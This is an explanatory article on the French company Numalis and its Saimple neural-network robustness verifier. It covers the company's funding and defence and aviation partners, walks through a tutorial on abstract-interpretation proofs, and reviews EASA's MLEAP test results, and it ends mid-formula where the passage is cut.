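# Numalis: French AI robustness validation and ISO standards work

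## Numalis: its origins, funding and customers

Numalis is a French software company in Montpellier. It sells Saimple, a tool that lets engineers prove how much a neural network's input can vary before the network's decision might change. Its intended buyers build systems in which a wrong decision can kill people or lose a lot of money: weapons, aircraft, trains, medical devices and banking software. *The no-guess company*, a Numalis slide deck from late 2025, lists 23 full-time equivalent staff, three quarters of them engineers or people with doctorates. The staff also write international standards on neural network robustness.

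Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep its level of performance when conditions or inputs change. For example, a network on board an aircraft may recognise a runway in a clear camera image but miss it in haze or when the sensor is noisy. Engineers usually check for this by collecting such pictures, running the network on them and counting the errors, but they can't test every possible picture. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can keep its value or go up or down by one shade, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴, and hardly anyone could tell them apart. Even a network that passes a billion tests may fail on one of the remaining images, which are practically all of them.

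Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove a property for all cases in a defined set instead of testing samples. They work on a description of the whole set, much as one can prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number without adding every pair. Numalis markets this difference by saying that "probably" safe is unacceptable in critical applications. This is an overstatement, since aviation safety rules themselves use probabilities of failure. A proof also covers only the changes that someone has specified mathematically, and haze in an image is harder to specify than a one-shade change to each pixel.

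### From rounding errors to neural networks

Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests* traces the company to the doctoral work of Arnault Ioualalen, now its chief executive. He and his supervisor, Matthieu Martel, who was at the University of Perpignan, studied the accuracy of arithmetic, above all in critical avionics code. They founded Numalis in 2015 to turn that work into a product, and the company took up AI later.

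Computers do most numerical work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop the rest. Double precision, the common format, keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones. With so few digits the order of the operations can matter:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

On paper, both sums equal 1. But double-precision numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so the processor can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. In the first line, the 1 is therefore lost before the subtraction. The second line gives the correct answer because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added.

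Martel (2012) calls this absorption in *Interprétation abstraite pour la précision numérique*. He also gives a less contrived example. For a nearly flat triangle with sides 9.00, 4.53 and 4.53, the usual area formula gives 2.71 instead of 2.34 when calculated with three digits. The whole error comes from rounding, which changes half the perimeter from 9.03 to 9.04. A number too large for its format raises an exception, but a loss of accuracy does not, so the programmer gets no warning.

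Numalis illustrates the stakes with two accidents: the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in 1991, in which 28 American soldiers died, and the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Only the first came from accumulated rounding, because the battery's clock counted in tenths of a second and a tenth has no exact binary form. Ariane's software tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer too small to hold it.

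Martel catches such errors by tracking two intervals for every number, one for the value in the machine and one for the error so far. Each operation combines the errors of its operands and adds a new one of at most half the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. For 0.1 + 0.2, the inputs have errors of up to 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the addition contributes up to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the total error is at most 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. The method doesn't require running the program on samples, and if the inputs are ranges, the bound holds for every value in them. This is abstract interpretation, a formal method that computes with a shape containing all possible values, so that the result contains every possible output.

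However, the bound can be much too wide. In one of Martel's examples, a loop multiplies a number by 0.618 twenty times, and the computed error grows even though the real error shrinks. Specialists call such a result an over-approximation, a computed set that contains every real output and possibly some that can never occur.

Very little of this depends on the errors coming from rounding. A neural network in use is a long but simple numerical program. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. An analyst can put an interval around each pixel, wide enough to cover the haze or noise in question, and the same kind of calculation then gives an interval for each of the network's final scores. If the score for "runway" must lie between 1.2 and 1.8, and every other score must stay below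 1.0, the decision is the same for every image in the set, even if there are 10³⁷⁴ of them. If the intervals overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may be real or may come from the over-approximation. Most networks don't have the open-ended loops that make ordinary code hard to bound, but their size makes them difficult to analyze.

The publications follow the same path. *Matthieu Martel*, an entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, lists his joint papers with Ioualalen from 2012 onwards. The first is on rewriting formulas into mathematically equivalent ones that lose less accuracy. In 2017 Martel and Ioualalen, with Nicolas Normand, described their company's products in *An Overview of Numalis Software Suite for Reliable Numerical Computation*. *Neural Network Precision Tuning*, published in 2019, is still partly about numerical precision, since it examines how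 few digits a network can work with.

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the French defence procurement agency, helped pay for the move by funding a project called CALVINN from 2018 to 2020 to produce the first tools for analysing neural networks with formal methods. According to *Projects Consortium*, Numalis' dated list of projects, industrial experts from Thales, Renault, Safran and MBDA, among others, took part. Safran and MBDA later became shareholders.

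### Investors

MBDA, the European missile maker, invested first. On 17 December 2019 Numalis (2019) announced that MBDA, after supporting a pilot site for a few years, was taking a minority stake alongside business angels. MBDA announced the investment in February 2020, which is presumably why both companies date the partnership to that year. In Shephard Media's *MBDA looks to grow AI technology validation*, MBDA's chief executive, Éric Béranger, said Numalis would supply building blocks for validating, and eventually certifying, the AI in MBDA's missile systems. Osborne reported in *MBDA Takes Stake In French AI Validation Specialist* that MBDA also cited Numalis's older skill of confirming numerical accuracy.

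The larger sum came on 7 November 2023, when Numalis (2023) announced a round of 5 million euros. Four investors stood behind it:

- Definvest, a fund for small companies of strategic value to French defence. The armed forces ministry put 100 million euros into it, and the public investment bank Bpifrance manages it.
- 115K, the venture capital fund of La Banque Postale, a state-owned bank.
- MBDA, for a second time.
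- Safran Corporate Ventures, the investment arm of the aircraft engine maker.

Alexandre Lahousse, the DGA's head of industrial affairs, explained the agency's interest. He said it was gradually putting AI into equipment for the forces and needed ways to supervise and control the algorithms and guarantee their integrity. A robustness proof can meet only part of that need, because it concerns a network before it goes into service and supervision continues afterwards.

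No funding round after 2023 is on record. In April 2026, Preqin's investor database entry, *Numalis SAS*, still listed the 2023 round as the latest, with a valuation of 17.1 million euros. The entry counts four deals but gives a total equal to the amount of the last one, so the earlier amounts are evidently missing.

Since 2024, Numalis has added AICET, a service that tests and certifies the AI skills of a company's employees against a French reference document, AFNOR Spec 2401. It advertised AICET alongside Saimple in June 2026 in Business France's *Numalis*, a profile for the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Numalis also claims an integration with IBM. The late 2025 deck has a slide that reads "Integrated in IBM watsonx.governance", which is IBM's product for keeping track of AI models and their risks. A slightly older version of Numalis' *The no-guess company*, from September 2025, has no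 such slide, so the integration is probably recent. The slide does not explain what the integration does. It might run Saimple from inside IBM's product or merely pass on a report, and no IBM page seems to confirm either.

### Customers and project partners

Numalis shows its "partners and clients" together on one slide. The rough breakdown of names below relies on its project list, which is more useful because it gives a sponsor and a consortium for each project.

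| Relation to Numalis | Organisations | In what |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Definvest, 115K, MBDA, Safran Corporate Ventures | Stakes of 2019 and 2023 |
| Sponsors of specific studies | DGA; SNCF; MBDA; European Space Agency | CALVINN, FM-VNN, HEAXPLAIN; DetectAI; VALERIA; AITIVE |
| Public funders of joint projects | European Commission; Occitanie region; Bpifrance | AI4DEF, JEY-CUAS, CONVOY, GENIUS, MLEAP, NoLeFa; RAHW; SimTAI |
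| Project partners | Airbus, Leonardo, GMV, Thales, Dassault Aviation, LNE, Oktal SE and many others | The same projects |
| Listings | OECD and Confiance.ai tool catalogues, France Digitale's start-up map | Entries for the tool or the firm |

The sponsors of studies come closest to paying customers. SNCF, the French national railway, sponsored DetectAI from 2021 to 2023. Numalis analysed networks, of a kind autonomous trains might one day carry, that find signalling panels along the track, and helped SNCF write a document on validating such networks. VALERIA, for MBDA, dealt with neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in defence uses. In FM-VNN, Numalis worked with LNE, the French national testing laboratory, on networks that divide satellite images into regions, and compared how well the networks resist noise with how well they classify. In HEAXPLAIN,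 on a subject from Dassault Aviation, Numalis used relevance, a measure of how much each part of the input influences the output, to explain why a network turned or fired in simulated air combat.

All of these are studies, and none is a documented case of a network in service whose approval rested on Saimple. Numalis wrote in 2023 that major names in French industry already trusted it, but it did not identify any companies or contracts. The VivaTech profile lists SNCF, PwC and La Banque Postale in the field for the booth number, so they probably hosted the stands where visitors could find Numalis. The listing is not evidence that any of them bought a licence.

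The European defence projects are larger, and Numalis is a small part of each. Airbus led AI4DEF, a project from 2022 to 2024 on what AI could add to situational awareness, decision-making and planning. Leonardo, the Italian defence group, led JEY-CUAS over the same years, with 38 organisations working on detecting and defeating drones. Its goal was a preliminary design with partial tests. Numalis (2022) described its share only as help with "some security aspects".

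Numalis's role in CONVOY is a little clearer. It helps to design the AI and assess its reliability. The Spanish company GMV leads the project, which uses drones, ground robots and eight types of sensor to look for mines and improvised explosives. Numalis reported on joining that the European Defence Fund pays 4.9 million euros, spread over ten partners. Airbus (2024) lists CONVOY among its own projects under the fund, which confirms that the project exists but not what Numalis does in it. GMV also leads the more advanced sequel, GENIUS, which runs from 2024 to 2026 and uses ground, air and space data.

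MBDA, which is owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, is a shareholder of Numalis and has sponsored a study there. Branches of MBDA also belong to the AI4DEF, JEY-CUAS and GENIUS consortia. Because of these ties, MBDA, Airbus and Leonardo do not count as three separate sources of outside opinion on Saimple.

There is less information about Numalis's work in space and rail. AITIVE, a project for the European Space Agency, studied mathematical ways to design and verify AI that steers a spacecraft. The partners were the University of London, the French civil aviation school ENAC and the company Spinworks. On its slides, Numalis calls the project the validation of an embedded AI system for space exploration, which sounds more finished than the description in its project list. The slides also include TELLi, a project on self-piloting trains. TELLi is missing from the project list, so it is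 unclear who sponsored it or what work Numalis did.

Numalis has also worked on smaller civil projects. For SimTAI, Oktal SE generated artificial sensor data, and Numalis used Saimple to check the robustness of the model trained on that data. In RAHW, Numalis and the University of Perpignan returned to the founders' first subject, how to move a network onto a small chip with less precise arithmetic without losing its robustness. Numalis also worked with LNE and Airbus Protect on MLEAP, a project for the European aviation safety agency, and it is part of NoLeFa, a pilot for testing under the EU's AI Act.

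The company has good standing in French defence circles. It went through an accelerator run by Bpifrance and the DGA and joined GICAT, the trade association of the land defence industry. In February 2025, the armed forces ministry held a panel on evaluating military AI during the AI summit in Paris. Ioualalen sat on the panel, and Numalis showed Saimple there to visiting delegations. These ties are evidence of access and interest, but not of how well the tool works.

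### The link to Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai was a four-year French research programme on trustworthy AI for critical products. It started in 2021, led by the research institute IRT SystemX, and aimed to develop a shared set of methods and software tools for designing, testing and eventually certifying such AI. Thirteen founding members ran it, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and the research bodies CEA and Inria. The news site ActuIA put the funding at 45 million euros, while the programme reported 30 million from the state's investment programme.

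Numalis' account of its part in the Confiance.ai programme is misleading. Its *Launch of the Confiance.Ai program* reports that Ioualalen presented Saimple at the official launch on 1 July 2021, and adds that the programme unites 13 industrial companies and SMEs "of which Numalis is honored to be a part". Numalis was not one of the thirteen, or one of the twelve start-ups that the programme chose from 44 candidates that December to share up to 1.2 million euros. Both lists are in the programme's press release, *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates* (2021).

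Numalis did, however, join by another route. In the second half of 2021, ActuIA reported that Apsys, LNE, Numalis and the aerospace laboratory ONERA had also become partners and were contributing expertise and technologies. If that report is right, Numalis was more than a nominal partner. Its specific contribution is unclear, because the public accounts do not link any particular use case, thesis or software component to the company.

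Confiance.ai's founding members presented their method and a catalogue of components on 7 March 2024, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024). Numalis states on its slides that Saimple is also in the programme's catalogue, and OECD's *SAIMPLE*, an entry in a second catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, contains the same statement. The OECD entry describes the tool much as the company's marketing does and gives no test results, so it is best read as a directory listing.

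## How to check a neural network with Saimple

To check a network with Saimple, an engineer needs the trained network, a validation set of inputs with known correct answers, and a mathematical description of how inputs may change in use. Saimple then attempts a proof for one input at a time. The description needs the most care because the proofs cover only the changes it describes.

### Define the domain of use and the perturbation

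The domain of use is the range of conditions in which a network has to work. The *MLEAP final deliverable*, a report by the European aviation safety agency (EASA) on its project with Numalis and others, describes this domain for a network that spots craters during a spacecraft landing. The camera takes greyscale pictures of the ground at angles from 20 to 90 degrees. Gamma radiation can leave bright straight lines less than two pixels wide on the pictures, and light reflecting in the lens can leave halos.

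A perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as noise, blur or brightness, with a stated maximum size. For the radiation, the project let the pixels along a line change by up to 255 shades, the whole range from black to white, and kept the rest of the image fixed. For a halo, it used a disc and a ring, each with its own maximum. The project used an academic tool, ERAN, but Saimple offers similar control. An engineer can apply noise to a whole image or draw a mask around part of it, as Numalis' *Design improvement* does with the outline of a metal casting. According to Numalis' *Neural network validation*, users can also define their own noise with standard noise libraries.

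The usual, simpler choice is to let every pixel go up or down by at most some amount δ, independently of the others. Few real disturbances behave like this. When the light changes, all the pixels get brighter together, and blur can change the pixels at an edge by dozens of shades while leaving a plain wall as it was. A proof for one shade of independent noise is almost no evidence that the network can handle either. The proof may also fail because of speckled patterns that no camera would produce. Numalis concedes that modelling real disturbances takes expertise that few of a customer's staff have. The EASA project tested for blur and brightness in photographs of dented aircraft by measuring performance on 522 altered images, without attempting a proof.

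### Load the network

Saimple reads networks in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. EASA notes that it handles most of the format but not custom layers, so a team that uses one will probably have to rebuild it from standard layers. Saimple supports convolutional networks (common for images), residual networks (in which some connections skip layers) and recurrent networks (for sequences). It also works with support vector machines, and Numalis now lists decision trees and random forests as well.

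Saimple's support for detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, was in beta when EASA's report appeared, and the late 2025 slides list detectors as supported. A detector such as YOLO computes a huge number of candidate rectangles and hides those with a low "objectness", its score for whether a rectangle contains anything. Saimple analyses the hidden rectangles too, which in the EASA project could produce a result file of several hundred gigabytes. The engineer therefore has to filter the output and confine the noise to the area around the objects of interest.

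Language models remain a research topic at Numalis. According to EASA, a more basic reason for the delay, which applies to most such tools, is that nobody has properly defined local robustness for text. A word such as "not" can't be changed by one per cent the way a pixel's brightness can.

Even a supported network may be slow to analyse. For the dent detector, the project replaced SiLU, a smooth activation function, with LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines and is easier to bound. The project then had to retrain the network, and its performance changed noticeably on one of the two kinds of dent. Any proof after such a swap holds only for the new network, so the team has to deploy that one or start again.

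### Choose the property

For a classifier the main property is local robustness, a guarantee that the decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. Numalis and the ISO standards call this stability. If f(x) is the decision for input x, the condition is:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then f(x′) = f(x)

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), an early application of abstract interpretation to neural networks, used the same idea. Verifiers generally accept a broader form, set out in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025), in which every input with property P must produce an output with property Q. For example, P might be "within δ of this photograph" and Q "the runway score is the highest".

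A network that estimates a number, such as a distance, rarely gives exactly the same output twice, so the engineer sets a tolerance and checks that the output changes by less than that. This property is called sensitivity.

A reachability check determines whether a system can reach a given state or output from a given set of starting states. When a collision-avoidance network turns the aircraft, the turn changes the network's next input, and this repeats for many steps. The check therefore needs a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and someone has to build this loop around Saimple. Any over-approximation in one step carries into the next, so the bounds tend to widen.

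### Propagate the region through the layers

Saimple calculates with several proprietary abstract domains, which are the kinds of shape used in abstract interpretation. The teaching example below uses two well-known domains, boxes and zonotopes, and Saimple's own calculation may differ.

The network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and each may change by up to d. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

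h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A = h₁ + h₂

B = h₁ + 0.1

With unchanged inputs, A is 1.2 and B is 0.9, so the network chooses A. A box represents each quantity by its own interval. At d = 0.04, x₁ lies between 0.56 and 0.64 and x₂ between 0.16 and 0.24, so their sum lies between 0.72 and 0.88 and their difference between 0.32 and 0.48. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. Adding the intervals gives the ranges for A and B.

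| Quantity | Boxes, d = 0.04 | Boxes, d = 0.1 | Zonotope, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| A | 1.04 to 1.36 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| B | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| A − B | 0.06 to 0.54 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

At d = 0.04, the lowest possible A is above the highest possible B, which proves the decision. At d = 0.1, the boxes overlap, so they don't prove it. This overlap is an artifact, because an A of 0.8 requires h₁ = 0.6 and a B of 1.1 requires h₁ = 1.0, but h₁ must have the same value in both scores.

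A zonotope keeps the link by recording where each variation comes from. Let e₁ and e₂ be two unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Then:

x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₂

h₁ = 0.8 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂

h₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

A − B = h₂ − 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

In the subtraction, h₁ cancels, and A leads by at least 0.1. The separate ranges for A and B still overlap in the zonotope column, so a tool that computed a zonotope but compared only those two ranges would fail to prove that A leads.

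The zonotope is exact here because neither ReLU has an input that can change sign. If an input z can lie anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, ReLU has a bend in the middle, and the zonotope has to cover the bend with a straight band. Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, gives the usual rule, which replaces z with

λz + μ + μe₃, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

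The new unknown e₃ represents the uncertainty added by the band. Tsao applies this to another small network, whose output must stay above 0.5. Boxes bound the output between 0.44 and 1.08, which doesn't prove that it does. The zonotope bounds it between 0.544 and 1.145, which does prove it, though the upper bound is looser than with boxes. The real minimum is 0.64, so both domains over-approximate the output range.

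More precise methods take longer. Analyzing a network with boxes can take only seconds, but the boxes are often too loose, while the most precise methods can't be used on large networks.

### Read the result

Numalis's slides show two outcomes for a picture of a runway, "guaranteed to classify as runway" and "not guaranteed to classify as runway". "Not guaranteed" doesn't necessarily mean unsafe. In the example, boxes prove A only for d below 0.05, but the true limit is 0.15, where x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.35 produce a tie. At d = 0.1, the proof fails because of the boxes, even though the network still always chooses A. At d = 0.16, the network does make errors, such as choosing B when x₁ = 0.44 and x₂ = 0.36.

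Engineers often want to know the maximum stable space, the largest region around an input within which the decision is proved not to change. Saimple expresses it as a "delta max", the perturbation size above which it can no longer guarantee the decision, and finds it by repeatedly halving the search interval. In the example, a search from 0 to 0.2 with boxes would fail at 0.1 and 0.05, succeed at 0.025 and converge on 0.05. With zonotopes, the same search would converge on 0.15. Delta max thus depends on the analysis as well as the network, so two networks can be compared fairly only with the same perturbation and tool settings.

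The units also matter. In a case study on sign-language digits, Numalis searched for delta max between 0.00001 and 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, one shade of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The top of the search range would then be about a quarter of a shade, which is too small for an 8-bit image to store. Such values may still help to rank two networks, but they don't show that either can tolerate visible noise.

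A stable decision can also be wrong, because the proof compares the network's answers with its original answer, not the correct one. If the right answer in the example were B, boxes would still prove A at d = 0.04. EASA reports that all of the dent detector's detections, including the incorrect ones, remained stable under a change of about one shade. Engineers should compare the decisions with the correct answers first and count stable errors separately.

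Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Suppose the final product runs on a chip that rounds everything to two decimal places. The inputs x₁ = 0.451 and x₂ = 0.349 lie just inside the true limit, and in exact arithmetic A wins by 0.902 to 0.9. On the chip the inputs become 0.45 and 0.35, and the scores tie. Teams often convert a trained network to lower-precision numbers to fit it on small hardware, so they should load the converted version into the verifier where possible and recheck performance on the target device. The verifier must also account for its own rounding, which Numalis has probably addressed, given its founders' background.

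### Investigate what was not proved

EASA's report gives three possible reasons for a failed proof: the region contains an input that really changes the decision, the network was poorly trained, or the over-approximation is too wide. The easiest way to tell them apart is to look for a counterexample, such as by running the network on the corners of the region or using an attack program that searches for bad inputs. Finding one shows that the decision really does change within the region. If the search finds none, one may still exist, and a more precise analysis is worth trying.

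Splitting the region can help. At d = 0.1, the engineer could cut each input's range into five equal parts, which makes 25 small boxes. In the worst box, x₁ runs from 0.50 to 0.54 and x₂ from 0.26 to 0.30. A is at least 0.96 there and B is at most 0.94, so boxes alone now prove the decision over the whole region. This method suits networks with few inputs, because the same cut in a 28 by 28 image would make 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

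*Design improvement*, a general guide on Numalis's website, recommends looking for the layer where it first becomes unclear which of two answers the network will give. Saimple displays results for each layer. In the example at d = 0.1, the ranges for h₁ and h₂ are exact and the overlap first appears in the final scores, so an engineer would first suspect that the overlap comes from the analysis rather than from the network.

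Errors in the data sometimes cause unstable decisions. When the EASA project checked a network for heart rhythms, it found that several of the recordings with unstable decisions were mislabeled.

### Examine what the decision depends on

Stability doesn't explain a network's decision, so Saimple also computes relevance. On an image, it marks pixels that raise a class's score in red and pixels that lower it in blue. In an example from Numalis, a network correctly recognised an airliner with a score close to 1, but many of the most relevant pixels lay on the clouds and mountains behind it. The engineers painted the top of the picture, including the aircraft, in a uniform colour, and the network still classified it as an airliner. When they painted the bottom in a second colour, the classification stayed the same, and the only relevant pixels lay along the border between the two colours. The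 training pictures had a similar border between sky and land or cloud, and the network had probably learned to use it. A proof of stability for the original photograph could have succeeded without revealing this.

The relevance picture only raised the suspicion, which the repainted images then confirmed. Numalis warns that relevance in an unexpected place isn't always a fault, because a network may work differently from a person. EASA adds that experts can disagree about what is acceptable and that different methods can give contradictory results. Relevance is therefore useful for deciding what experiments to run, but it is a poor way to decide whether a network passes or fails.

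Most relevance methods examine one input at a time. In 2021 and 2022, Numalis worked with the European Space Agency on an "abstract gradient", which covers a whole region of inputs. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input variable, that show how much an output changes when that variable changes slightly. The abstract gradient gives a lower and an upper bound for every slope across the region.

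In the example at d = 0.1, A − B equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 throughout the region, so its gradient is always (1, −1). Raising x₁ by 0.01 adds 0.01 to A's lead, and raising x₂ by 0.01 subtracts the same amount. At d = 0.25, the region also contains points where x₂ is larger than x₁. At those points h₂ is zero and so are both slopes, so the bounds on the slopes widen to between 0 and 1 for x₁ and between −1 and 0 for x₂. An ordinary gradient at the centre would still be (1, −1) and wouldn't show that the slopes change elsewhere in the region.

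The choice of output to examine also matters. At d = 0.1, A is 2x₁, with gradient (2, 0), so x₂ does not affect A. But x₂ raises B, which can then overtake A. A relevance picture for the winning class alone could hide such an input, so the strongest rival class is worth examining too.

EASA's report describes the abstract gradient as unpublished, which makes it hard to judge how tight Numalis's bounds are. There is published work on the general idea, however. Singh's *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* has a chapter on proving properties of derivatives. It includes a case study on whether a network for income data is monotonic, meaning that its output moves in only one direction as an input rises.

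### Map the validation set

After repeating the search for many inputs, Saimple can draw a robustness map. Each point is an input from the validation set, blue if stable and yellow if unstable. The user can open a point to see its label and delta max. A yellow cluster may reveal a weakness that an average would not show, such as instability on craters seen from a low angle.

Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of its own point, so a blue area on the map may not be safe throughout. Suppose every pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and delta max is 0.05. Each proof then covers a tenth of the range of each pixel. For a 28 by 28 image, that is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, and a thousand proofs cover at most 10⁻⁷⁸¹. Most of the remainder is meaningless static, so this fraction doesn't measure risk, but almost all new photographs from the same camera will also fall outside the proved regions. For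 those photographs, the map provides only statistical evidence, which is better if the validation set is a fair sample of the domain of use.

### Correct the network and write the report

After finding weak areas, the team usually goes back to the training data. In the casting study, the network missed some defective parts and, judging by relevance, seemed to rely on flaws at the outer edge. Numalis suspected that these flaws were too common in the training set and proposed adding examples until the types of defect were balanced. After retraining, the team has to repeat the whole check, because a change that helps one class can harm another. It should also set some inputs aside for the end, because it may otherwise tune the network to the images meant to test it.

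Saimple puts a timestamp on each validation, compares versions of a network and exports the results for a report. Engineers can use its programming interface to run the same checks automatically whenever the network changes. For someone else to judge the outcome, the report needs at least:

- the exact network file, and any scaling of the inputs before they reach it;
- the domain of use and the perturbation, with units;
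- the property, and the version and settings of Saimple;
- the numbers of inputs with a proof, with a counterexample and with neither, and how many of the decisions were wrong to begin with;
- the hardware on which the team rechecked the network.

A reviewer can't inspect the proprietary domains behind a "guaranteed" result, and an error in them wouldn't show in the report. The reviewer can, however, attack the network inside a region that Saimple has declared stable, where a single counterexample would refute the proof. The reviewer can also repeat some of the checks with a tool whose methods are public. For example, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes the abstractions used in PyRAT, a French tool that is also based on abstract interpretation. If both tools prove the same cases, a hidden error in Saimple becomes less likely. If only Saimple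 proves them, its domains may be more precise, but the reviewer has to take that on trust.

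## What published tests show, and how Saimple compares with academic verifiers

The main public evidence on Saimple comes from MLEAP, a 2022–2024 study of how aviation authorities could approve machine learning. EASA commissioned the study and published its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). Its authors came from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, and according to the disclaimer the opinions are theirs, not EASA's. The report is better evidence than marketing material because it includes tests that failed, but it isn't independent, since Numalis helped run the tests and grade the tools.

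The consortium tried formal verification on six tasks and used Saimple for four of them.

| Task | Tool | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting craters in 32 by 32 greyscale images | ERAN, modified | Every pixel, by up to 1 or 2 shades | Proofs for up to 1,212 of 1,312 images at 1 shade and 157 at 2 |
| Finding cars and pedestrians (tiny YOLOv3) | Saimple | Noise on 1 to 15% of the image | 15 to 75 minutes per image, no count of proofs |
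| Classifying heart rhythms | Saimple | Two noise levels | At the higher level, no proof for over two thirds of one class |
| Finding dents on aircraft (YOLOv5) | Saimple | Pixels in and around each detection, by about 1 shade | All detections in 48 images stable, nothing useful for larger changes |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech (Wav2Vec) | Saimple | Slight noise on the whole recording | Two words stable at every level tried |
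| Avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | nnenum | Whole ranges of flight situations | Seven of ten properties proved, counterexamples to three |

### The crater test

The crater test has the most complete numbers, but it used ERAN, not Saimple. The consortium trained a small convolutional network on about 1,000 images from the Rosetta comet mission, then ran ERAN with two abstract domains, zonotopes and the more precise but slower polytopes. At one shade, zonotopes proved the decision for 1,129 images and polytopes for 1,212, so at least 83 of the zonotope failures came from the analysis rather than the network. At two shades, the counts fell to 72 for zonotopes and 157 for polytopes. The consortium reports no search for counterexamples, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,155 images left unproved were really at risk.

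Proofs were easier for realistic defects, which touch fewer pixels. When only the pixels along a simulated radiation streak could change, ERAN proved 99.8% of decisions for changes of up to 15 shades and 50.3% for the full range from black to white. For halos, it proved 83.6% at one shade and 33.4% at ten.

These averages combine very different results for the two classes. For full-strength radiation, ERAN proved 67.5% of decisions in one class and 24.6% in the other, which the consortium attributed to inadequate training. A lander that misses a crater may crash, so it matters whether craters are the weaker class. The report leaves this unclear because the classes are labelled 1 and 2 in the results, but craters are class 0 elsewhere in the text. The percentages also imply 1,228 images instead of 1,312, which the report doesn't explain.

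The streak proofs cover only part of the stated domain of use, which allows any number of streaks anywhere in the picture. They also hold for only one training run. When the consortium removed about 10% of the training images and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped sharply, but it recovered when 12% were removed. The first images removed mostly showed craters from directly above, and the next ones showed them from about 30 degrees. The network had apparently learned these as two kinds of crater and did badly when one kind became scarce.

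### The tests with Saimple

The dent detector was Saimple's most demanding published test with a clear result. The network has more than 21 million parameters, and each analysis took about half an hour. The network made 105 detections in the 48 images, of which 61 were correct and 44 were stable but wrong. For larger changes, the over-approximation was too wide for the MLEAP Consortium to conclude anything.

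The bounds were still informative at one shade. Saimple put the objectness score of one confident detection between 0.9296 and 0.9297, and that of a doubtful one between 0.4477 and 0.4616, a range more than a hundred times as wide. The consortium saw the same pattern in other detections but wanted further study before relying on it.

After the switch from SiLU to LeakyReLU, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 66.9% to 14.6% on one kind of dent and rose from 52.1% to 80.1% on the other, though the figures may come from different test sets. When the consortium then tested the original SiLU network for blur, noise and brightness, the network's performance mostly collapsed. The proofs and the stress tests therefore concern different networks, and neither network passed both.

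Saimple was more useful on the heart rhythms. The network classified three of the five classes with at least 97% accuracy, and the other two with 78 to 80%. Class 3, one of the two weaker classes, was also the one where Saimple failed to prove most decisions stable at the higher noise level. The report calls those decisions unstable, but a failed proof doesn't establish that. The difference between classes is still a good reason to look at the data, which is how the consortium found the mislabelled recordings.

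The other two tests mainly show that the analysis can run. The tiny YOLOv3 test was meant to measure computing time. The consortium described the speech test as a world first, but ran out of computing power before finding a noise level at which the words "thank you" might change. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet properly interpret the relevance results for speech.

### Collision avoidance

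ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that take five numbers describing two aircraft and choose among five manoeuvres. The consortium used nnenum to test them because it wanted exact answers. The tool proved seven properties and found counterexamples to properties 2, 7 and 8, including 35 for property 2. The consortium nevertheless describes ACAS Xu as proven safe "in most case tests". It also argues that rare situations need no separate test if the whole domain is already proven safe, but the three refuted properties mean that it hasn't been.

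These properties also each concern a single decision, not the sequence of decisions that keeps two aircraft apart. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, for such closed-loop problems.

### How the verifiers differ

A complete verifier is a tool that, given enough time, always either proves a property or finds a counterexample. MIPVerify does this by turning the network into a set of constraints for an optimisation program. The difficult part is ReLU, which behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, explain how to encode it with a switch θ that must be 0 or 1. For a = ReLU(z), a tidied version is:

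a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M(1 − θ), a ≤ Mθ

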